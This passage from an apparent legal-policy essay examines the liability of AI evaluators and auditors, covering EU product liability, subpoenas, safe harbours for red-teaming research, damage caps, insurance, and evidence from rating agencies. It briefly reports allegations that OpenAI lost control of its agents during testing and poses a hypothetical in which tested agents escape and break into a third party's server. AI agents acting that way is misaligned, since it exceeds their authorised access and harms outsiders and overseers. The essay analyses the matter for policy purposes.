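If the hospital never read the statement, the patients have to argue that the developer would have held the model back if the nonprofit had warned of the danger. Their evidence against the developer could then weaken their case against the nonprofit. California alleges that OpenAI "aggressively moved forward" with testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. If the patients proved the same about their developer, the nonprofit would reply that such a company would have ignored one more warning. The patients could answer that a published warning is harder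 to ignore than an internal one, because customers and regulators can read it.

Some states ease this burden in certain kinds of cases. New Jersey, for instance, presumes that people would have followed a product warning if one had been given. A judge might hesitate to presume that a developer would have delayed a valuable release because of an evaluator's report, since delay costs far more than following a product warning.

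A few courts compensate patients for a lost chance. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts doctor had failed to diagnose stomach cancer in a man who had a 37.5% chance of survival at the time, and the court upheld damages in proportion to that chance. If the hospital patients had lost a 41% chance of avoiding injuries worth $60 million, the same method would give them $24.6 million. But courts have mostly confined this approach to medical negligence, and a California appeal court rejected it even in a medical case, *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991).

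### Europe's easier rules cover the developer

European law will soon spare some claimants most of this work. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The directive's preamble (*Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024) confirms that AI systems count as products, even when customers use them over the internet, and that their developers count as manufacturers.

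Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to private property or data. It would therefore help the hospital patients but not the company that lost $40 million or the developer's shareholders. Once the patients present enough facts to make their claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which would help a great deal with incident logs.

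The court must presume that the model was defective if the developer refuses to disclose the evidence, if the model didn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If a defect is proven, the court must presume that it caused the injury when defects of that kind typically cause such injuries. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patients need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely, and they don't have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

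None of this applies to an ordinary certifier. The Directive lists manufacturers, importers and, in some circumstances, distributors and online marketplaces among those who can be liable, but not testers, auditors or notified bodies. The nonprofit provided a service and published information, but the Directive doesn't cover services as such, and its preamble excludes information from the meaning of "product".

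There are two possible exceptions. The first is that a company that presents itself as a product's manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on it is treated as the manufacturer. In a 2022 case about a coffee machine that had caught fire, the EU's Court of Justice read the earlier version of this rule broadly and held that Philips counted as a producer because its mark was on the machine, although a subsidiary had made it. A claimant might try this argument against an evaluator whose badge appears on a model's website. It would probably fail, because buyers would understand from an "independently tested" badge that somebody else made the product.

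The other exception is more realistic. If an evaluator also supplies software that watches the model and blocks dangerous actions, that software may be a component of the product, and the evaluator could then be liable for defects in it even without being at fault. This is a good reason for evaluators to keep assessment separate from supplying safeguards.

The patients could still sue the nonprofit for negligence under national law, which the Directive leaves in place. But they would lose the Directive's help with proof, because its presumptions concern defective products and its disclosure duty applies to defendants in product claims. Nor could a court use the Directive to make the nonprofit disclose its files in a suit against the developer, because the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

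A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with claims based on fault. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* explains that it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for harm caused by AI systems. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in February 2025 and published the formal withdrawal that October. Its withdrawal matters less for suits against evaluators than for other AI claims. The disclosure orders would have applied mainly to providers and users of high-risk systems, and the presumption about how fault influences an AI system's output would have been hard to apply to a careless review.

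In Europe, the patients may not need to sue the nonprofit. The developer cannot reduce what it owes them by proving that a careless evaluator contributed to the accident, though it could try to recover some of the money from the evaluator under national law. Weil wants a similar result in the United States and would make developers strictly liable for the dangers that remain despite reasonable care. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would impose strict liability in some cases where an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it.

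### Evaluators as witnesses

An evaluator may have to produce its files even when nobody is suing it. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more incidents than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the company reported these cases itself, that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims.

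The state is seeking court orders, civil penalties and any profits from the alleged misconduct. It has not named an evaluator as a defendant. The complaint lists 100 "Does", placeholders for unnamed defendants, but California lawyers include them routinely.

OpenAI has given California a reason to want evaluators' files. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesman cited the publication of "detailed technical and independent reports" as evidence that OpenAI takes the problem seriously. If OpenAI makes that argument in court, the state can ask what the independent investigators saw, what they requested but did not get, and what OpenAI removed from their drafts. The investigators' notes could show this better than the published report.

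California's rules let either side subpoena people outside the case, and METR is based in the state. A confidentiality agreement normally doesn't defeat a subpoena, although the agreement may require the evaluator to warn the developer, which can then ask for a protective order. The evaluator could also object that a request is too broad or expensive, but such objections usually narrow the request rather than defeat it.

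Evaluators have a better argument for keeping interviews confidential. In *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998), two business professors had interviewed employees of Netscape, Microsoft's rival, for a book, after promising to keep what they learned confidential. Microsoft wanted the tapes and notes for its defence in an antitrust case. The federal appeal court in Boston refused to order the professors to hand them over, reasoning that academics who gather information for publication need protection much as journalists do, and that Microsoft could question the employees directly. METR's staff could similarly argue that developers' employees will stop talking to them if every conversation can end up in court. Courts can still order disclosure, however, and would be much less sympathetic if the evaluator were the defendant and its own interviews were the best evidence of what it knew.

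A developer might try to keep a review secret by having its lawyers commission it. American law protects documents prepared because of expected litigation, but a review does not qualify just because lawyers commissioned it. After a data breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers arranged for the security firm Mandiant to write a report. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to its customers' lawyers, because Mandiant would have done similar work even without the prospect of a lawsuit. A review meant for publication would be even harder to protect. A developer could more plausibly protect a private review that its lawyers needed to advise it on a likely suit.

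More requests are likely. In the same month, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) alleges that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. An evaluator's unpublished warnings to a developer would be strong evidence of what that developer knew.

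Documents from these cases could reach the hospital patients. In *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003), the federal appeal court for California strongly favoured letting claimants in related cases see documents covered by a protective order, to avoid repeating the same discovery. A state court would apply its own rules, but its judges also have an interest in avoiding duplicate work. The patients might also learn about the mistake from a newspaper if the state's lawyers found an email in which the nonprofit's staff discussed skipping the logs, and it became a trial exhibit.

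## What legal protections have been proposed for evaluators and auditors?

Some of the proposed protections stop a developer from punishing an evaluator for its methods or findings. Others limit what an evaluator or auditor owes to people who lose money or get hurt when its assessment is wrong. Writers on AI often call both a safe harbour. The first kind takes nothing from those people, but if the second kind stops them from suing over a careless favourable assessment, they bear the loss themselves unless somebody else pays.

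Brundage and colleagues partly conflate protecting auditors from developers with protecting them from people harmed by a system, such as patients. They worry that auditors, who usually have far less money than developers, could face liability out of proportion to their fees and would then refuse to audit the riskiest systems. But their example is a developer that sues over honest findings after its share price falls, which is a reason to protect auditors only from developers. They do warn against a "liability gap", in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the scope of the audit.

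### Promises by developers

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* in response to leading developers' terms of service, which prohibited much of what safety researchers do. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator copied existing pictures.

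One proposal asks developers to make two voluntary commitments. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a developer would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, waive its terms of service where they conflict with the research, and give up claims under copyright law's ban on bypassing technical locks. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts and would restore any that it suspended by mistake. Researchers need both commitments because a developer that promises not to sue could still stop their work by suspending their accounts.

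The technical promise is difficult to carry out because developers must tell researchers from criminals who claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. They also suggest an alternative, in which the developer offers a transparent appeal after a suspension. They concede that a developer could undermine advance approval by choosing only a few partners or leaving out its critics.

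"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" argues that, most importantly, the developer should not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves in their security research policies. Under those terms, a developer that dislikes a researcher's findings can decide that the researcher acted in bad faith and withdraw the protection.

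Developers have adopted some of this. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, though the scope remained unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for outsiders to report security flaws to companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. A company that adopts it promises not to sue, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and agrees to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorised work. Under HackerOne's guidelines, the company may not decide alone that research was in bad faith and cannot withdraw the protection retroactively.

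Standard safe harbour text means researchers don't have to interpret a different promise from every company. But companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older one for ordinary software is on by default in new programmes. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but that does not show it has adopted the AI version.

These promises would do little for the nonprofit that opened the incident logs and published bad news. Longpre and colleagues wrote about testing models already released to the public, but the nonprofit read confidential documents under a contract. A developer could adopt all of their proposal and still sue over the three pages, because waiving the terms of service does not waive a confidentiality agreement. An embedded evaluator therefore needs the access agreement itself to include a promise not to sue over published findings, with an exception for a short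 list of secrets.

### What governments have offered

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, put the idea of a safe harbour to the American government. They pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect security researchers but had done nothing similar for AI safety research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supported a safe harbour for independent evaluators and noted that more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter calling for one. A footnote distinguishes this from proposals to protect developers, such as the protection that California later dropped from SB 813. The report says the safe harbour would "indemnify" research, but the researchers were asking for a promise not to sue. An indemnity is a promise to pay, which raises separate problems.

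In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy covers people who test for a security flaw, take care to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve security. It does not bind state prosecutors or stop a developer from suing. It also may not cover someone who tests whether a model deceives its users, because deception isn't obviously a security flaw. Researchers also asked for an exemption from the copyright law against bypassing technical locks, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, partly because it thought their difficulties had causes other than that law.

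The European Union published the final version of its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing the models or publishing the findings. In return, evaluators must meet certain conditions. For example, they must not deliberately disrupt the model or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases.

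The 30-day limit addresses the risk that a developer will withhold an embarrassing passage until after a release. But the code has gaps. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, and signing is voluntary. Meta refused to sign. The promise appears among the duties on monitoring models after release, so it doesn't clearly protect someone who reviews an unreleased model or an internal risk report. The code also gives evaluators no express right to sue a developer that breaks the promise.

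### Limits on claims by the public

Immunity for good-faith work would block every claim against an attester that honestly believed its verdict. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which an auditor approves a self-driving car's AI system without reservations and the system then causes an accident. It suggests considering an exemption or an insurance scheme, because few people would do such audits if the liability were too heavy. Some public bodies already have this kind of immunity. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, generally does not pay damages unless it acted in bad faith. But Parliament created the authority and can question its leaders, while a developer usually chooses its own evaluator.

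If an attester is immune from suit, the victims bear its share of the loss unless the developer covers it, and even a rich developer may not have to cover all of it. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), a case about a worker injured by a grape harvester, the California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer did not have to pay the employer's share of damages for pain and suffering, even though the employer was immune from suit. Suppose the patients' $60 million consists of $20 million for medical bills and lost earnings and $40 million for pain and suffering, and a jury assigns 30% of the blame to an immune nonprofit. If courts treated the nonprofit's immunity in the same way, the developer would owe the $20 million and 70% of the $40 million, and the patients would lose the remaining $12 million because of the immunity. To avoid this, a legislature would have to make the developer pay the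 immune attester's share.

A narrower rule would make attesters liable only for *gross negligence* or recklessness. California courts describe gross negligence as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do. The rule would probably protect a team that read 300 files and missed one important log, but it would not protect a team that claimed to have read everything and opened nothing. Judges often leave the many cases in between to a jury, so the rule protects attesters better against paying damages than against an expensive lawsuit. Victims of ordinary carelessness would have to bear the loss or seek compensation from the developer.

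Recklessness is harder to prove because it normally requires that the attester knew of the risk and ignored it. This can perversely leave an evaluator whose staff discussed the logs, worried about them and ran out of time in a worse position than one whose staff never thought about them, because the discussions are evidence of recklessness.

*Damage caps* are simpler. Section 323 of Germany's Commercial Code limits what an auditor owes if its carelessness harms the company it audits: €16 million if the company's securities trade on a regulated market, €4 million for other banks and insurers, and €1.5 million for most other companies. The company bears any loss above the cap. The cap for listed companies was €4 million until 2021, when Germany raised it after the collapse of Wirecard, a payments company whose auditor had approved its accounts for years. The same reform removed the cap for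 gross negligence in audits of listed companies.

In June 2008, the European Commission recommended that member states limit the liability of listed companies' auditors, except for deliberate breaches. States could set a maximum sum, limit auditors' liability to their share of responsibility for the loss, or let auditors and clients agree on a limit. The limits would also cover claims by third parties, but injured parties should still get fair compensation. The Commission worried that so few firms could audit large companies that losing one to a lawsuit would harm the market. The same worry applies to AI, which has even fewer experienced evaluators.

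That condition is difficult to reconcile with a fixed cap on liability for harm from a widely used model. Germany's limit applies to each audit, however large the loss. If an AI evaluator's liability were capped at $5 million, a hundred injured patients could recover up to $50,000 each, but ten thousand could recover at most $500 each.

Under *proportionate liability*, each defendant pays only for its own share of the blame. The usual alternative is *joint and several liability*, under which claimants can collect the full loss from any careless defendant that still has money. Congress restricted this in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Under the main anti-fraud provisions, a defendant now owes the full loss only if it broke the law knowingly. An auditor that was merely reckless normally owes only its own percentage, so investors bear the share that a bankrupt company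 cannot pay.

The Act has two exceptions that would matter in a version for AI. If one defendant cannot pay, each of the others must cover part of the shortfall, up to an extra 50% of its own share. Investors worth less than $200,000 who lost more than a tenth of their wealth can collect the whole shortfall. Many of the hospital patients would easily meet such a test, but the company that lost $40 million probably would not. An AI law with the same exceptions would therefore protect the nonprofit much more from the company than from the patients.

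*Professional insurance* leaves victims' rights intact. The insurer pays claims up to the policy limit, and the attester's clients or donors fund the premiums. But policies for professional mistakes commonly exclude bodily injury because general liability insurance covers it, and general liability policies often exclude professional services. The nonprofit could buy both and still have no cover for the patients' injuries. Brundage and colleagues also report that some insurers are moving to exclude harm from AI, although others have begun to sell special cover for it.

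The table shows who would bear the loss if the patients won $60 million, the jury blamed the nonprofit for 30% of it, and the developer was bankrupt and paid nothing. It assumes ordinary carelessness, joint and several liability except where stated, and $20 million in assets.

| Rule | Paid by the nonprofit | Paid by an insurer | Left with the patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special protection | $20 million | None | $40 million |
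| Immunity for good-faith work | None | None | $60 million |
| Liability only for gross negligence | None | None | $60 million |
| Cap of $5 million | $5 million | None | $55 million |
| Proportionate liability | $18 million | None | $42 million |
| No special protection, with $10 million of insurance | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million |

The nonprofit's assets already limit what it can pay to $20 million. Under proportionate liability, the patients would therefore receive only $2 million less than with no protection, but the nonprofit would keep only that $2 million and would probably have to close anyway. Insurance is the only measure in the table that leaves the patients better off. To keep the nonprofit open as well, a legislature could require insurance and cap claims at the amount insured.

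### Why not let the developer pay?

A developer could indemnify its evaluator by promising to pay the evaluator's legal costs and any damages. The patients would benefit because a large developer can pay far more than the nonprofit can. An indemnity may also look like the only protection an unpaid evaluator can afford.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission has long held that a financial auditor is not independent if its client indemnifies it for its own negligence, because the risk of liability is one of the main things that keep an auditor objective. Its staff take the same view even of an indemnity limited to losses caused by management's deliberate lies to the auditor. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants is more lenient about that narrower indemnity in audits outside the Commission's rules. None of these rules applies to AI evaluators, but an evaluator could still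 expect a hostile lawyer to ask why anyone should trust its favourable verdict on a company that had promised to pay for any mistakes.

A developer that promises to pay for the nonprofit's defence will usually want to control it, but the nonprofit's best defence may be that the developer misled it, which the developer's lawyer would be reluctant to argue. The promise also becomes worthless if the accident bankrupts the developer. A court might also refuse to enforce it if the nonprofit had committed serious misconduct. In *Globus v. Law Research Service* (1969), the Second Circuit refused to let an underwriter collect on a company's indemnity because the underwriter had known that the offering document was misleading.

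A developer could instead pay in advance for an insurance policy that the evaluator chooses and the developer cannot cancel. Insurance also weakens the evaluator's incentive to be careful, but an insurer gains nothing when an evaluation favours the developer, and it can charge a careless evaluator more the next year. Siegel-Singh proposes a common fund for evaluators' fees. Such a fund could also buy the insurance policies, which would further reduce evaluators' dependence on any one developer.

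### Unpaid expert panels

Five professors who review a risk report for free and sign the result may be more exposed to liability than the nonprofit's staff. If they never formed an organisation, a claimant can sue any of them personally, and has more to gain from suing a professor who owns a house than a panel with no money. A university's insurance may not cover work outside a professor's job, and household policies commonly exclude professional work.

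The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 could help evaluators and auditors who volunteer for a nonprofit or a government body. It shields volunteers from liability for ordinary negligence within their duties, but not for gross negligence, recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing. Its definition of harm covers both financial loss and injury. The organisation stays liable, so it bears the loss instead of the volunteer, and if it cannot pay, the victim bears the loss.

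Three details could catch an AI panel:

- The Act covers work for a nonprofit or government body. Experts who volunteer directly for a commercial developer get no protection, so they would do better to work through a charity or university.
- A volunteer may receive reasonable expenses but not pay, or other things of value worth more than $500 a year. An honorarium of $5,000 would end the protection, as would a salary for the same work. METR's employees are therefore not volunteers just because METR takes no fee.
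- Volunteers must hold any licence or authorisation that the work requires. From 2029 a panel that conducts a covered audit in California without registering could lose the shield.

Doctors who review other doctors have a different protection, under the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986. In the early 1980s Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, accused physicians at a rival clinic of using hospital peer review to drive him out of business. A jury awarded him $650,000 on his competition claims, which the judge tripled, as the law required. Congress passed the Act while the case was on appeal, partly because it feared that such awards would discourage honest review. The Supreme Court restored Patrick's victory in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988). The Act did not apply to his case because the dispute predated it.

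The Act protects reviewers from damages if they:

1. reasonably believed that their action would further the quality of health care;
2. made a reasonable effort to obtain the facts;
3. gave the doctor notice and a hearing, or another fair procedure;
4. reasonably believed that the facts justified the action.

Courts presume that reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise. A reviewer who wins can also recover legal costs if the doctor's claim was frivolous, unreasonable, baseless or in bad faith. That would help an evaluator who could be ruined by the cost of a successful defence. The Act does not protect people who knowingly give reviewers false information, and it does not limit civil rights claims.

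These conditions would suit a panel that publishes unfavourable findings about an AI developer. The panel would have to look for the facts, let the developer respond before publication, and reach a conclusion that the facts reasonably support. The nonprofit that opened the logs would have a good claim to protection, while the one that left them unopened would struggle to show that it had looked for the facts. But Congress was mainly worried about suits by the doctors under review, who correspond to the developer, so the Act is a much weaker precedent for blocking suits by people injured after a favourable verdict.

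### What should a safe harbour leave out?

Any version of these protections should exclude statements the evaluator knows are false, whether about the model or about the evaluator's own work. An evaluator that says it read the logs when it knows it did not has not made an honest mistake that the law should protect.

*Undisclosed conflicts of interest* need a more careful definition. The safe harbour could exclude evaluators that fail to disclose conflicts a reasonable reader would want to know about, such as holding the developer's shares or earning a bonus for a favourable verdict. Readers who don't know about such a conflict can't discount the evaluator's opinion accordingly. Removing protection for every undisclosed interest would punish a panel member who forgot that a pension fund owned a few of the developer's shares. An evaluator that discloses a conflict should normally keep its protection,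 since most evaluators depend on developers for something, even if only for access.

Legal protection should also exclude harm from the testing itself. In August 2026 Meta blamed a testing incident on a misconfiguration by its contractor Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. Evaluators can therefore be accused of causing an accident as well as of failing to warn about one. Meta's statement does not prove that Irregular was careless, and a developer has an interest in blaming its contractor.

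Suppose a contractor leaves a test machine connected to the internet, and the agents it is testing break into a stranger's server. The server's owner does not have to show that anyone read or relied on a report. Because the contractor set up the machine, its mistake led to the damage much more directly than in the hospital patients' case. Free speech is also not a defence, because the mistake was a careless network setting.

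If AI agents escape during a test and harm a third party, the developer's promise not to sue does not prevent that third party from suing. HackerOne's safe harbour covers only AI systems that the company adopting it owns or controls, and the company promises to support researchers against other people's lawsuits only if their work was authorised. The parties could dispute whether the work was still authorised after the agents escaped.

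It is harder to say whether the developer may recover money from the contractor after compensating the server's owner. Under the European code, a signatory must not retaliate against an evaluator for its testing, and the listed exceptions mostly concern deliberate misconduct. A contractor covered by the code might therefore argue that a claim over a careless mistake is retaliation. A well-drafted safe harbour would let the developer recover a fair share of what it paid for damage caused by the test, but not revenue it lost because of what the evaluator published.

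## Does liability make attesters more careful or drive them away?

Supporters of liability expect attesters to check more if they may have to pay for a careless verdict. Opponents expect them to stop publishing verdicts, or to publish only pessimistic ones. Simple arithmetic shows how each of these three responses could happen, and researchers have found some evidence of all three among credit rating agencies and financial auditors.

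### What an extra check is worth

Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of containing a serious defect, and the nonprofit's ordinary review would miss such a defect 10% of the time. For $200,000, the nonprofit could also examine the incident logs, which would cut the chance of a miss to 4%. A missed defect would cause $1 billion in harm.

The check lowers the probability of a missed defect by 0.20 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. It therefore prevents $12 million of expected harm, 60 times its cost.

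The nonprofit gains much less from the check because it has only $20 million to lose. Even if victims could always recover damages, the check would reduce the nonprofit's expected damages by only 0.012 × $20 million = $240,000. If victims can prove negligence only one time in four, the saving falls to $60,000, and a nonprofit that cared only about its own money would skip the check. Lawyers call a defendant *judgment-proof* if it has too little money to pay the damages a court could award.

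These figures hold if the nonprofit pays only for defects that the check would have caught, but courts may be harsher. The check would catch six of every ten defects that the ordinary review misses, so any victim could argue that it would probably have caught the one that harmed them. If victims could win with that argument in all ten cases, the saving would rise from $60,000 to $100,000, which is still only half the cost of the check.

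| Situation | Expected saving for the nonprofit | Expected saving for its insurer | Does the check pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims always recover | $240,000 | None | Yes, narrowly |
| Victims recover one time in four | $60,000 | None | No |
| The same, with liability capped at $5 million | $15,000 | None | No |
| The same, with $100 million of insurance and no cap | $60,000 | $300,000 | Only if the insurer rewards or requires it |
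| The same, with claims capped at the $100 million insured | None | $300,000 | Only if the insurer rewards or requires it |

Insurance can make the check worthwhile because the insurer has more to lose than the nonprofit. But the insurer has to know whether the nonprofit did the check, and either charge less if it did or refuse cover if it didn't. If the premium is the same either way, insurance can make the nonprofit less careful, since it would lose nothing of its own in an accident that cost less than $100 million.

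Working without a fee mainly affects whether the nonprofit does the review at all. A paid auditor can add $200,000 to its bill, but the nonprofit has to raise that money from donations. It can avoid the expected liability at no cost by declining the review. It could also avoid most claims by publishing an unfavourable verdict on every model. Most of those verdicts would be wrong, because four in five of these models have no serious defect, but the people who missed out on a useful model would have nobody to sue.

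Many people who work for nonprofit evaluators took the job because they worry about AI, and they might do the check simply because it is worth $12 million to others. But it would be unwise to count on that motive in firms that enter the market because Illinois requires audits.

### How much evaluators have to lose

On these assumptions, an evaluator needs about $67 million at stake for the check to pay for itself. METR's $71 million in new commitments would put it just past that point, with an expected saving of $213,000. But commitments are promises of future money, and METR will need much of it for salaries. CNBC reports that METR received $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026.

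Illinois sets its threshold for catastrophic property damage at $1 billion. Even if METR had all $71 million available to pay damages, it could cover only about 7% of a loss that size. Accenture, with annual revenue of around $70 billion, could pay far more. However, claimants can usually recover damages only from the company that did the work, so a large group can limit its exposure by having a small subsidiary do the evaluations.

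### The rating agencies refuse

In July 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act exposed rating agencies to section 11 claims over ratings in registration statements. The agencies avoided this liability by refusing consent for their ratings to be included. Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* named S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS as the agencies that withdrew their ratings from public offering documents.

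Ford Motor Credit was about to sell $1.08 billion of securities backed by car loans. Federal rules required its prospectus to disclose any rating on which the sale depended, but Ford could not include the ratings without the rating agencies' consent, so the sale stalled.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) relented on 22 July, the day the change took effect. *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* (Cross, 2010) announced that issuers could omit ratings for six months. The SEC's staff allowed this through a *no-action letter*, a promise not to recommend enforcement against conduct that may break the rules. Ford went ahead without ratings in the prospectus. According to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Prices ABS Amid Uncertainty*, it increased the sale to $1.387 billion and got better terms than it had first suggested to investors.

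In November the SEC (2010) extended the relief indefinitely, noting that the agencies still refused to consent. More than eleven years later, Americans for Financial Reform (2022) was still asking the SEC to withdraw the Ford Motor Credit no-action letter that granted the relief.

The agencies kept rating bonds but refused the one use of their ratings that carried the new liability, and investors were willing to buy Ford's securities anyway. If a law made AI evaluators liable for what they write in one official document, they could likewise put their conclusions somewhere else.

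A law that barred developers from releasing a model without a verdict from an evaluator liable for that verdict would be harder to avoid. But if the few experienced evaluators all refused, the state would have to choose, as the SEC did, between stopping the market and waiving the rule. The SEC waived its rule so quickly that nobody knows how long the rating agencies would have kept refusing.

The Commonwealth of Massachusetts criticised the relief in a letter to the SEC. Hamilton (2011) reports that the state attorney general thought the SEC could instead have recognised new rating agencies willing to accept liability. New entrants would have weakened the established agencies' bargaining position, though probably not in time to save Ford's sale. However, a firm with no assets has little to lose by accepting unlimited liability, so a regulator would have to check whether a new agency could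 pay.

### Did liability make ratings better or just gloomier?

Dodd-Frank also made it easier to sue rating agencies for fraud. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared 18,606 rating announcements for bonds of American non-financial companies between January 2006 and 21 July 2010 with 8,019 such announcements between then and May 2012.

After adjusting for the companies' finances, they found that the odds of a bond getting a "junk" rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act. The odds of a false warning, meaning a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also seemed to pay less attention to the agencies' downgrades. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% around a downgrade before the Act and by 0.65% after it.

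Dimitrov and colleagues attribute these effects to asymmetric penalties. An investor may sue over a high rating on a company that defaults, but hardly anyone sues over a low rating on a company that survives. The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share. This supports their explanation, because earlier research suggests that Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect in those industries.

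The findings depend heavily on the statistical adjustments. Without them, average ratings improved after Dodd-Frank and the share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2%, as one would expect in a recovering economy. The measure of false warnings is also crude, since most junk bonds don't default in any given year. And because Dodd-Frank covered all the major agencies, there was no unaffected major agency to compare them with.

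Later work disputes the conclusion. *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (DeHaan 2016) compared ratings from 2004 to mid-2007 with ratings from mid-2009 to 2013, using several measures of accuracy, timeliness and stability. The agencies became better at ranking companies by their risk of default, and on the other measures they improved or stayed about the same. Lenders nevertheless relied less on ratings in loan contracts. DeHaan attributes this to the agencies' disastrous ratings of mortgage investments, which had damaged trust in all their work. Lenders' reliance on Fitch fell less, which fits this explanation because Fitch was blamed less.

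Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2018), in *The Rules of the Rating Game*, found a more mixed pattern in about 6,500 rating changes between 2003 and 2014. For non-financial companies, the average fall in bond prices around a downgrade grew from 0.70% before the financial crisis to 1.10% after Dodd-Frank. For banks and other financial companies, it shrank from 0.45% to 0.24%. Price reactions were strongest during the crisis, which Dimitrov and colleagues included in their pre-Dodd-Frank period, so some of the decline they found may have been a return to normal.

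Jankowitsch and colleagues chose financial companies because they are hard to assess. Advanced AI models are even harder to assess, so this result is a reason to doubt that liability alone would make verdicts more informative. When the truth is hard to find, an attester may do only enough work to protect itself from lawsuits.

Greater pessimism can also harm the organisations under review. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) estimates that, after the Act, companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment relative to similar unrated companies. An AI developer that feared an undeserved bad verdict might similarly delay a useful product or stop inviting evaluators.

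### What happened to auditors

American states have different rules on auditors' liability, so researchers can compare how auditors behave under them. When an auditor doubts that a client will survive the next year, it adds a *going-concern warning* to its report. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) found that financially distressed companies were more likely to get this warning in states where auditors faced greater liability. It also found that after the *Bily* decision in California in 1992 and New Jersey's statute of 1995 sharply restricted claims by outsiders, auditors in those two states became less likely to issue warnings, relative to auditors in states whose rules had not changed.

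This is better evidence of cause and effect than the rating studies, because it has a comparison group. It shows that liability changes what auditors publish, but not that the extra warnings were correct. *There's No Place Like Home*, which studied habits among local auditors rather than liability, shows that more warnings do not always mean better audits. Smaller audit firms were up to 6% more likely to issue first-time warnings in states where such warnings had been common the year before, and this produced more false alarms without catching more failures.

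In *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, Gaver, Paterson and Pacini examined 3,107 estimates of the money that insurers needed to pay future claims. They linked stricter auditor liability to more cautious estimates, meaning higher ones. A higher estimate helps if the insurer would otherwise have run short, but it can also overstate what the insurer needs.

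Research by Barbara Su and her coauthors is more encouraging. Fox School of Business' *What happens when auditors are sued?* reports that auditors facing a higher risk of litigation did better work and that their clients found it easier to borrow. Lenders risk their own money, so their willingness to lend suggests that the audits were worth more, but they may also have lent more readily because they could sue the auditor if the loan went bad.

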